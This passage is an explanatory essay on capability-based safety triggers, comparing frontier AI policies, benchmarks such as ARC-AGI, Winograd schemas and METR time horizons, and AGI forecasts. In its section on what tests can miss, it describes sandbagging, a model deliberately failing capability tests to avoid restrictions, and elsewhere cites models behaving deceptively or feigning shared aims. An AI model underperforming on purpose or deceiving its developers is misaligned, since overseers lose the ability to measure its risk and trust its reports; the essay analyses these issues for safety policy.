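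Karnofsky also worries that methods might change too quickly for researchers to notice a model developing dangerous goals. He fears that a country a few months ahead might gain a great military advantage, which would tempt its rivals to steal the model or neglect safety to catch up. He therefore wants security that can resist foreign intelligence services in place before a model reaches this trigger.

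OpenAI would consider a model Critical in this domain if an AI agent did research better than any person, or if progress ran at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Four months at that speed would bring as much progress as 20 months at the 2024 pace, so a company that waited for the faster progress to be sustained might find that its models had already passed several other thresholds.

Automated research may speed up progress less than this. Suppose people spend 60% of the time between one model and the next on work that AI could do instantly, and the other 40% waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. Progress would then be only 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as fast, however capable the AI was. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about self-improvement, described earlier, rest on obstacles of this sort. These obstacles are a good reason to measure the overall pace of progress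 as well as the share of the work that AI does.

In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed a red line under which no AI should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that nobody has settled what meaningful approval would be. An engineer can approve a thousand changes a day while understanding almost none of them. The paper proposes four minimum safeguards. One is that developers should still understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models after AI has taken over much of the work. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

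### Vague thresholds and interested judges

Many of the thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" and "substantially". Two honest people could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts that the first thresholds are rough, but argues that companies should publish them early and improve them with experience, as they do with their products.

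This is reasonable while the dangerous ability is clearly some way off. A model that cannot answer basic questions about biology is below the threshold, however the threshold is interpreted. But once models do well on the easy tests, whether a company can sell its product may depend on exactly what "meaningful" means. *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports* notes that by 2026 Anthropic had acknowledged growing uncertainty in measuring thresholds, particularly in biology. Numbers like Karnofsky's 10% would help, provided companies agree to them before seeing the results.

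*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if people had written triggers in 2020, they might have promised to stop when an AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. It concludes that companies should pause, because models have now done such things or come close. But nobody made those promises, and a trigger chosen in 2020 might have been a bad one. A model that lies in an artificial test may be unable to do much harm. However, the post does show how easily people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, which is a reason to write triggers down.

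Companies also judge themselves. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide and a committee of the board oversees them. Outside experts may test a model, but only if OpenAI thinks its release calls for deeper testing and suitable testers are available. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the competitor had done so, announce the change and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to stay more protective than the competitor.

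Karnofsky defends escape clauses like this one because a careful company that stops alone might hand the lead to a careless one. But a promise with such a clause is weakest during a race, when people most need it. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to keep risks low in the long run, and wants outside auditors and regulators to enforce them.

### What the tests can miss

The margin described earlier allows for ordinary underestimates, but it may not be enough if a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that fails 30 laboratory trials because it has learned that failing leads to fewer restrictions would get the same score as one that lacks the ability. OpenAI plans to respond by finding ways to get the model's best performance, or by assuming the highest ability that the evidence allows.

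Similarly, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company could not rule it out. This approach causes false alarms, which keep useful models from doctors and security engineers. It makes sense to accept several false alarms to avoid missing one real danger, because a false alarm usually causes months of delay and a missed danger could kill many people. But if every new model sets off a company's alarm, its staff and customers will press it to move the threshold.

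Tests also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Karnofsky admits that today's list may have missed the most important ones, but he argues that many dangers call for the same safeguards. Protecting a model's weights from theft, for example, would help whether the thief wanted a weapon, a hacking tool or something nobody had predicted. Triggers are less suitable for harm that builds up through many small incidents, such as a slow loss of trust in what people read, because no single ability marks the start.

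### Capability and risk

A model's ability is only one part of the risk it creates. Suppose that ten people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon and that each has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is

10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year,

or one in a century. If a model raises each person's chance to 1%, the figure becomes 0.1, or one in ten years. If safeguards then stop nine of the ten from getting any help, it falls to

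9 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.019,

or about one in 53 years. The model has the same ability in the last two cases, but the risk is about five times lower in the second.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider this difference in "Risk thresholds for frontier AI" (2024). A risk threshold sets how likely a given amount of harm may be before it becomes unacceptable, for instance one chance in 10,000 a year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. It directly addresses what people care about, and it lets them compare AI with other dangerous industries such as nuclear power. But nobody can estimate the risk reliably. In the example above, the number of people who would try is a guess, and doubling it doubles the estimated risk.

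Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. They say companies should decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding what to do with a particular model. They think regulators have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, since a catastrophe would kill many people who never bought the product.

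This arrangement also gives companies and governments a reason to revise a trigger when conditions outside the model change. If every firm that sells DNA began to screen its orders reliably, the same advice from a model would be less dangerous, and a regulator could safely raise the threshold. If a new laboratory machine on the market let amateurs skip the hardest steps, the regulator would have to lower the threshold, even though no model had improved.

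## Do the limits of deep learning mean a long wait?

Premise 3 of the argument for delay is that the missing abilities are far off. People usually support it by listing things that deep learning does badly. In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford, asked 25 experts to name such weaknesses, and published their answers in 2021. Several of the weaknesses have since disappeared, so we can now use her interviews to test how much knowing about a weakness helps predict how long it will last.

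### Forty limitations and five open questions

Cremer wanted a wide range of arguments more than a representative poll. Fifteen of her interviewees worked in machine learning or other computer science, and the rest included philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and mathematicians. She asked them questions such as what deep learning would never be able to do. Her standard was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which she defined as software that performs like an average adult on tests of the mental abilities needed for economically useful tasks. The definition did not require physical abilities such as walking or carrying things.

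The interviewees named 40 limitations of deep learning. Cremer reported them without saying who had named each one, and she did not judge which were real. She warned that some overlapped and that her study could not show how fundamental any of them was.

She also looked for issues that optimists and pessimists both cited in support of opposite conclusions, and found five:

- Abstraction: do neural networks form abstract ideas effectively? A network that recognises chairs may have learned what makes something good to sit on, or only what chairs usually look like.
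- Generalisation: how encouraging is it that networks cope with examples they have not seen before, when the new examples may closely resemble the old ones?
- Explanatory models: does AI need compact models of cause and effect, and can deep learning build them?
- Emergence of planning: will a network learn to make long, detailed plans if its training environment is complex enough?
- Intervention: does a system have to learn by acting on the real world, and can deep learning support that?

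The optimists thought that larger networks with more data might acquire new skills such as planning, and that small improvements to existing methods could be enough. The pessimists thought that essential insights were missing and that more data could not practically replace them. The two sides could therefore agree that a network planned badly but disagree about whether fixing it would take two years or fifty.

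### Where five of the limitations stand

In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Cremer and Whittlestone restated limitations from these interviews as 34 abilities that machines would need, and used them to map possible canaries. One was grammar. Linzen and Baroni (2021) wrote that neural networks had learned a surprising amount of syntax but still fell short of human competence. Chatbots now write long documents with hardly any grammatical mistakes, and few researchers would still list grammar as an obstacle to AGI.

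The 34 also included mathematical reasoning, including the ability to find proofs. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s (OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)). That is the company's own account, but independent mathematics tests show a similar improvement.

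The experts also said that AI could not navigate irregular, complex environments where rewards are unclear and feedback is slow. The best models can now do something like this in puzzle games they have never played, but they still can't handle a busy kitchen.

Learning from small amounts of data is partly solved. A model can work out a new puzzle's rule from three examples, but only after training on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes.

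Continual learning, the ability to keep learning as new data arrives, remains a weakness of LLMs. A new employee who is corrected after mixing up two customers will usually not do it again. The numbers inside an LLM normally stop changing when its training ends, so a correction doesn't carry over to later conversations unless other software saves it and adds it to the model's input.

These five limitations are too few to give a success rate for the whole list, and they were not chosen at random. But they show that limitations named in the same interviews, by experts using the same methods, can last for very different lengths of time. A reader in 2021 could not have told from the list that AI would manage mathematical proofs before it could remember a customer's name.

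### Puzzles made to expose a gap

The best-documented attempt to measure a gap in AI's abilities is the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. People take about 30 seconds per task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and need no special knowledge. Every task has a different rule, so memorising old answers does not help.

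AI did badly for years. In 2020, 913 teams entered a competition on the first version, and the winning program solved about 20% of the tasks by trying huge numbers of possible rules. Making language models larger hardly helped, because the models mostly retrieved and blended patterns from their training data. Scores rose sharply in late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer. One of them, o3, scored about 76% that December.

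Cremer's pessimists could fairly say this proved them right, since greater size had not been enough and progress had required a new idea. But somebody found it within five years of the interviews. A researcher can be right that an essential insight is missing and still be wrong to expect a long wait for it.

*ARC-AGI-2*, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required solvers to combine several rules. It also dropped tasks that near-trivial methods could solve (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). People needed about five minutes per task. The foundation tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every task could be solved, but a typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

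The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few controls, but gets no instructions, not even on how to win. She might press a key, see a block slide until it hits a wall, and work out that she has to slide it onto a patch of the same colour. An AI has to explore in the same way. Later levels combine the rules learned in earlier ones.

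The score depends on how many moves the AI needs compared with a person. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1.

If a person needs 10 moves and the AI needs 100, the AI scores (10 ÷ 100)² = 1%. A low score can therefore mean that a model solved a level in far more moves than a person needs, though at first most models made little progress.

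| Test | Released | Early score | Best score reported here |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 competition) | 97.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 competition) | 90.4% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (September 2026) |

The competition entries used far less computing power than the commercial models in the last column, so part of each rise comes from greater spending. The scores still rose very quickly. In March 2026 *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these tests, said the poor results on interactive games suggested "fundamental gaps in adaptive exploration capabilities". In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on these games. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly everything in one of its two set-ups.

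### Two scores for the same model

The two September scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows the model each screen of the game and passes back its move. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a conversation when it gets too long. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

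A chess player who forgot the reason for each move after making it could leave notes, but would still spend much of the game working out the plan again. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness at its lowest reasoning setting, well above its score in the Standard harness at the highest setting.

An earlier model had benefited in the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense old material. Chollet accepted settings like these as long as they are available to every customer and nobody developed them for the test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the official harness, the rise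 from Sol to Astra was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The jump from 7.8% to 38.3% is the more worrying result for judging how long a gap will last, because it didn't require training a new model. Part of the apparent inability to explore was an inability to remember, and a change in the surrounding software largely removed the memory problem within the length of a game.

The scores may overstate the models' abilities. The foundation suspects that companies have trained models, deliberately or not, on enormous numbers of puzzles like those in its first two tests. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours, although nobody had mentioned the code or the test. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the third test's format became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved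 much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than the predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

Astra's result is harder to explain by persistence alone, because with the Provider Adapter it used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. That is an easier standard than the scoring baseline The Decoder reported at the launch, which was the second-best of ten players. But ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games, and admits it was wrong.

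ARC Prize nevertheless does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same move in the same position always has the same result. Someone who runs a restaurant may have to deal with a broken oven, a rude customer and a new tax form on the same evening, and there is no definite point at which she has succeeded.

### Harder mathematics and longer tasks

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, tests research-level mathematics using problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched the hardest set, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it in September 2026. Epoch has declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

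The two figures come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. The corrections could explain some of the rise from 5% to 98%, but hardly all of it. A more important limit is that people chose the problems, so the test cannot measure how well a model decides which questions are worth years of work, as mathematicians must.

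METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, measures something closer to ordinary work. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then see which of the tasks a model can complete. They use the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The curve they fit has roughly the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ),

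where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1 ÷ 2. Suppose that k is 1 and the horizon is eight hours. The model will succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour ones, so an employer who needs reliable work should think of it as a two-hour model.

METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR has too few long tasks to give a more exact figure, and it calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

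The rate of growth is also uncertain. Over 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, but several later estimates put the doubling time at about four. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings,

which is 14 months at the faster rate and 24 at the slower one. Either would be short compared with the time it takes to set up a regulator. But nobody knows whether the trend will continue, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have a clear goal and a score, while a month of real work usually involves a colleague who changes her mind.

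Even so, some AI researchers treat the horizon as evidence that would change their minds. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees named coding milestones more often than any other kind, and several cited METR's measure. One interviewee would be impressed by a model that wrote 10,000 lines of code without an error. Coding milestones are much easier to check than an abstract ability such as "concept formation", which was also on the list from Cremer's interviews.

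### Gaps that have lasted

Many confident forecasts about self-driving cars have been wrong. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AGI cannot arrive before a car that can drive itself anywhere, because most adults can drive and so any AGI should be able to. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far off, and he considered driving a very low bound.

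Brooks was right to be sceptical about self-driving cars. Elon Musk had talked of a million self-driving Teslas within a year, but Brooks correctly predicted that there would be no true Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now carries passengers without a driver, but only in areas it has prepared for.

The inference from self-driving cars to AGI is weaker. Urmson's estimate was partly about how long the cars would take to spread. One of Brooks's readers quoted another interview to him, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and gradual expansion over the following decades. Brooks replied that Urmson clearly thought a car able to drive anywhere was 30 to 50 years away. Even if such a car is that far off, the argument works only if AGI is defined to include driving. It puts no lower limit on when a system could match people at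 everything they do at a desk.

Poor long-term memory is a weakness in desk work too. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), described earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten abilities, such as mathematics, reasoning and visual processing, and give each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues think companies disguise this weakness by letting models reread very long records of earlier work. This may work quite well, but the model has to find the relevant part of the record each time.

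The scores are a year old, and the total doesn't show which abilities a system lacks. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory at all, which would make it strange to work with but possibly dangerous as a hacker. ARC Prize's results also suggest that keeping better notes can help a system a lot on a task that lasts an hour, but it is unclear whether notes would be enough for a job that lasts a year.

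AI agents do worse on real research than on tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't support a general rule, and stronger models have appeared since, but these cases show that an agent can run every experiment correctly and still fail to produce research an expert would accept.

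Many AI researchers expect that closing gaps like these will take new methods. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of the 475 respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question did not ask about dates, though people often quote the result as a forecast that AGI is far away. Somebody who answered "very unlikely" might still have expected someone to find the missing idea the next year. AI companies are not relying on scale alone, as the arrival of reasoning models showed.

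### How forecasts have moved

AI researchers' estimates of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive hardly changed between surveys in 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, or by 2061. In a similar survey in 2022, the date for a 50% chance was 2060. In the next survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in 2023 and published as "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", it was 2047.

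These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116. That is 69 years after their date for HLMI, which in these surveys roughly means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It is hard to see why the gap would be so long, so knowing how to build AI does not seem to make people good at forecasting it.

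The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. If it does arrive by then, their median date is 2050, and a separate group of people with strong forecasting records gave 2047. The condition matters. Combining the two expert figures gives only about

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

by 2050. The definition is also demanding, since the system has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

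The same institute found that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to move forecasts of AGI earlier, though perhaps by less than the results suggest. If companies train models for the tests, scores can rise faster than the models' ability to do a job, so a forecaster who underestimates scores could still be right about when AGI will arrive.

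Volunteer forecasters on the website Metaculus give much earlier dates. In July 2026 they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and a "first general AI system" in October 2032. The second must also be able to assemble a model car, so doubts about robots probably explain part of the four-year difference. In 2020 the equivalent forecast put general AI about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 the forecast date was 2031, slightly earlier than it is now.

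The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads, has also changed direction more than once. It published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, moved its forecasts to later dates that year, and brought them forward again in April 2026, when it thought METR's horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months. Revising forecasts is sensible when new evidence arrives, but frequent revisions make it risky to plan around any one date. A government that started and cancelled five-year programmes in response to these changes would not have completed any of them.

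### A late median and an early chance

A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. It doesn't show how likely AGI is to arrive much earlier or later. The researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, but also a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, only four years after they answered.

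Suppose that in 2023 a government had decided that its preparations would take ten years. If the chance rose evenly between the two dates, it would have been

10% + (6 ÷ 20) × 40% = 22%

by 2033. A minister who heard "2047" might have thought she had fourteen years to spare before starting. According to the same researchers, she would have had more than a one in five chance of being too late even if she started at once.

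One of the optimists whom Cremer interviewed explained why honest forecasts tend to spread out like this. Some reasonable accounts of AI progress imply a 50% chance of HLMI within ten years. Anyone who puts the overall chance at 0.1% can therefore give those accounts a weight of at most

0.1% ÷ 50% = 0.2%,

so she must be 99.8% sure that they are wrong. Few people could defend that much confidence about a technology nobody understands well.

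Suppose a sceptic gives the fast accounts a weight of only 20% and is otherwise certain that HLMI is more than forty years away. Her median is also more than forty years away, because most of her probability lies there, but she has to accept a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years. She could therefore be a sceptic about AGI and still want a safety programme to begin immediately.

### What a known gap says about time

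If AI lacks an ability, AGI has not arrived by any definition that requires it. Estimating when it will arrive also requires knowing what is slowing progress. The ARC Prize Foundation partly answers this in *ARC-AGI-3*, arguing that reasoning models can automate work where the underlying model knows enough about the subject and each answer can be checked exactly. A computer can check a proof or run a program thousands of times an hour, but drugs and self-driving cars have to go through the slow real-world testing that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

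This account fits the record fairly well. AI has progressed quickly in mathematics, software and puzzle games, and slowly in robotics, driving on open roads and judgement about research. This pattern gives LeCun some support, because the abilities he is waiting for are mostly in the slow group. But hacking is in the fast group, because an attack on a practice network clearly succeeds or fails. Slow progress in robotics therefore gives network defenders no extra time.

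Pointing out an ability that AI lacks can also lead engineers to build it sooner, even if its absence is what keeps AI harmless. The third ARC test came with $2 million in prizes, and companies like to announce that they have beaten a test their competitors failed. When Cremer and Whittlestone drew up their list, they warned that a better understanding of the milestones on the way to advanced AI could help people reach them.

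## Do common sense and world models work as triggers?

An ability that AI lacks and companies are racing to build could still make a useful alarm, if people notice when AI gains it and the danger comes later. A river gauge upstream of a town meets both conditions. The council and the residents agree which mark means a flood, and a gust of wind can't push the reading past it. High water takes ten hours to travel from the gauge to the town, and the town needs six to evacuate.

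A trigger for AI must meet the same four requirements: a definition people accept, a test that a system can't pass by a shortcut, arrival before the danger, and enough warning time. The argument for delay depends on all four. Premise 1, that current systems lack the ability, is only as clear as the definition and the test. Premise 2, that harm requires the ability, is false if the danger can arrive before the ability does.

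### A pronoun test for common sense

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that needs no expert judges. It uses Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences that differ by only a word or two. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, gives this example: "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak." Here "he" refers to the man, but if "heavy" replaces "weak", it refers to the son. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so to tell who "he" is, a reader has to know that weak people struggle to lift things and that heavy things are hard to lift.

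The pairing keeps simple tricks from working. A program that always chooses the person named first will get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong. If the tester picks one sentence from each pair at random, the program will score about 50%, no better than guessing. People score around 95%.

Levesque and colleagues also wanted the test to be "Google-proof", meaning that counting which words appear together online would not help. They rejected a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together, and replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

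"The Winograd Schema Challenge" allows any method but expects a successful program to need knowledge of space, time, emotions and social life. The paper considers the strong claim that anything that passed the test would very probably be thinking as people do, but settles for the weaker claim that it would be behaving in a way that, in people, shows thinking.

At first the test looked very hard. Six programs entered a contest in 2016, and the best scored 58%. NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* records that nobody won a prize and the second round never took place. In 2018, systems based on the language model BERT did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer. Then, in May 2019, a team led by Vid Kocijan, a graduate student at Oxford, reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences. By November another team had reached 90.1%.

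### Why the designers did not accept the pass

Two of the test's designers, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, later worked with Kocijan and Gary Marcus on a history of it. That history, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), concluded that machines had beaten the test without acquiring reliable common sense.

One problem was that some sentences contained clues to the answer. In one, a tree falls in a storm and crashes through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs far more often than trees, so a program could choose the roof without working out what had happened. Researchers found such clues in 37 of the 273 sentences, or about 14%. When another team corrected for clues, lenient scoring and answers that models might have learned from their training data, the scores of existing models fell significantly.

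The test was also narrow. Only one schema dealt with what people believe about other people's beliefs, and hardly any dealt with crafts such as knitting. A program that can interpret a pronoun using the fact that small things fit into large containers might still be unable to use that fact to load a van.

Kocijan and colleagues think the designers' deeper mistake was to assume that a machine would have to solve the problem the way people do. A doctor could test her patients' fitness by asking them to get to the fifth floor, but only until the building installed a lift. Similarly, language models trained on enormous amounts of text could work out what the pronouns referred to, seemingly without solving the problem as people do.

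Other researchers had warned the designers years before the test was beaten, which is a reason to doubt that the designers simply changed the standard after losing. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever tricks to solve the schemas without solving the problem of understanding. In April another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student could probably do it.

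The result would have been awkward for anyone using the test as a trigger. If a government had promised in 2012 to start a safety programme when a machine scored 90%, in November 2019 it would have had to either break its promise or fund the programme because of a result that its own expert advisers considered weak.

The 2012 paper praised the test because failure would make a program's lack of understanding obvious to anyone. It was right about this, since a program that picks the heavy person as the one doing the lifting is clearly missing something. But a trigger needs a test that gives good evidence of an ability when a program passes, and a test that is good at exposing the ability's absence may not do that.

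Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (2019) tried to repair the challenge with WinoGrande. They paid online workers to write about 44,000 similar problems and used an algorithm to remove those with statistical clues. The best systems scored between 59% and 79%, depending on how much training data they had, while people scored 94%. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4. Kocijan and colleagues think many WinoGrande problems are flawed because inexpert writers often broke the rules that made the original schemas hard to game.

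The 90.1% score on the original schemas came from the same team at the Allen Institute, which Etzioni ran. When he wrote in February 2020 that Alexa could not answer his question about the trophy, his own researchers had already built a system that answered nine out of ten such questions. He had tested a consumer product, but the ability had appeared first in a laboratory. A government that watches only products will lose some of its warning time.

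### Common sense in 2025 and 2026

Chatbots still make basic common-sense mistakes. In February 2026 the software company Opper asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but 42 recommended walking. Opper then asked each model ten times, and only five models were right every time. It also asked about 10,000 people, and roughly 72% chose to drive.

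The human result makes it hard to choose a pass mark. If common sense is what nearly all adults share, a test of it should not fail more than a quarter of them, as this one did. A system could meet a pass mark of 72% and still give silly advice one time in four, but a pass mark of 100% would imply that many people lack common sense.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* measures common sense by agreement. The researchers asked models and a large group of people whether a statement is true and whether most other people would say so, then compared their answers. Most models scored below the median person, and some small, freely available models did better than larger commercial ones. If common sense measured this way doesn't rise with a model's other abilities, it can't serve as a warning that those abilities are growing.

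Results on video tests are different again. In 2025 researchers at Meta released IntPhys 2, a test that shows pairs of clips of possible and impossible events. In an impossible clip, a ball might roll behind a screen and vanish. People were almost always right about which events were possible, but the best models did little better than chance.

So premise 1 is false for common sense if the test is the original pronoun puzzles, but it was true in 2025 if the test is IntPhys 2. People who say that AI lacks common sense usually mean something broader than either test, such as never making a mistake that a sensible person would find absurd. That standard is reasonable for a self-driving car, but it would probably trigger action on AI risk very late, because a system that makes absurd mistakes once a week could still do serious damage at other times.

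### What has happened to Etzioni's canaries

In *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, a conversation Stanford HAI published in October 2020, Etzioni also called his canaries trip wires. He said that if one went off, AI was closer than people had thought, and that until then the danger was hypothetical and might be decades or even centuries away. He said none had gone off yet.

The limited Turing test was the first trigger AI met. Etzioni had wanted a substantive conversation on a rich topic, and ChatGPT could hold one by the end of 2022. He told Stanford HAI that he would begin a proper Turing test with the SAT, the American university entrance exam, and that nobody would want to rely on GPT-3 to take it. In March 2023, less than two and a half years later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 in reading and writing and 700 in mathematics.

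Machines have since passed a short version of the full Turing test as well. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. By the standard in Etzioni's article, this would mean human-level AI had arrived. But Etzioni told Stanford HAI that the test in practice mostly measures how easily people are fooled, and that a true Turing test would have to be careful and comprehensive.

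Self-driving cars are harder to judge. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver, Waymo's own researchers found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. By that measure the cars drive better than people. But a Waymo can drive only in areas the company has prepared, while a person who learned to drive in Phoenix can also drive in Oslo. Etzioni required human-level driving without saying whether he meant driving as safely as people or being able to drive in unfamiliar places.

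The AI doctor has been partly achieved. Google tested its AMIE system against 20 primary-care doctors in 159 scenarios, with actors playing patients and describing their symptoms by text. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnosis and empathy, according to results published in *Nature* in 2025. But text chat suits a language model better than it suits a doctor, and AMIE did not have to examine a swollen knee or persuade a frightened patient to go to hospital.

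Etzioni's interviewer thought the remaining canary, a machine that formulates its own learning problems, was the best one. Etzioni described it as a program that would decide what to learn, label its own data and write the formula that scores its mistakes. Researchers have built systems that do part of this. In "Absolute Zero" (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one language model invent programming problems and then solve them, while ordinary software ran the code to check the answers. The model needed no examples from people, but people had decided that it should learn programming and had written the scoring rule.

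Whether each of Etzioni's canaries has died has been a matter of degree, and people can disagree about it for years. He wrote as if each would die suddenly. He could have avoided such disputes by naming a number, such as a crash rate on all public roads in a country, and an action to take when it was reached.

### Three meanings of "world model"

The term "world model" has a more basic problem with definition, because researchers use it for at least three things. It can mean an internal representation of some environment that a network has built up while learning another task. It can also mean a planning module that predicts the results of possible actions so that the system can choose between them. Finally, it can mean a generated simulation, such as a video or a game-like scene that responds to a user's controls.

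Under the planning-module definition, DeepMind's MuZero set off the trigger in 2019. It learned to predict what mattered for choosing moves in chess, Go, shogi and 57 Atari video games, without being given the rules, and used the predictions to plan. Nobody treated this as a warning about AGI, reasonably, because MuZero's model covered only the game it was playing. LeCun wants a planning module that covers the ordinary physical world. But to use that as a trigger, we would also have to specify how much of that world the module must cover and how accurate it must be.

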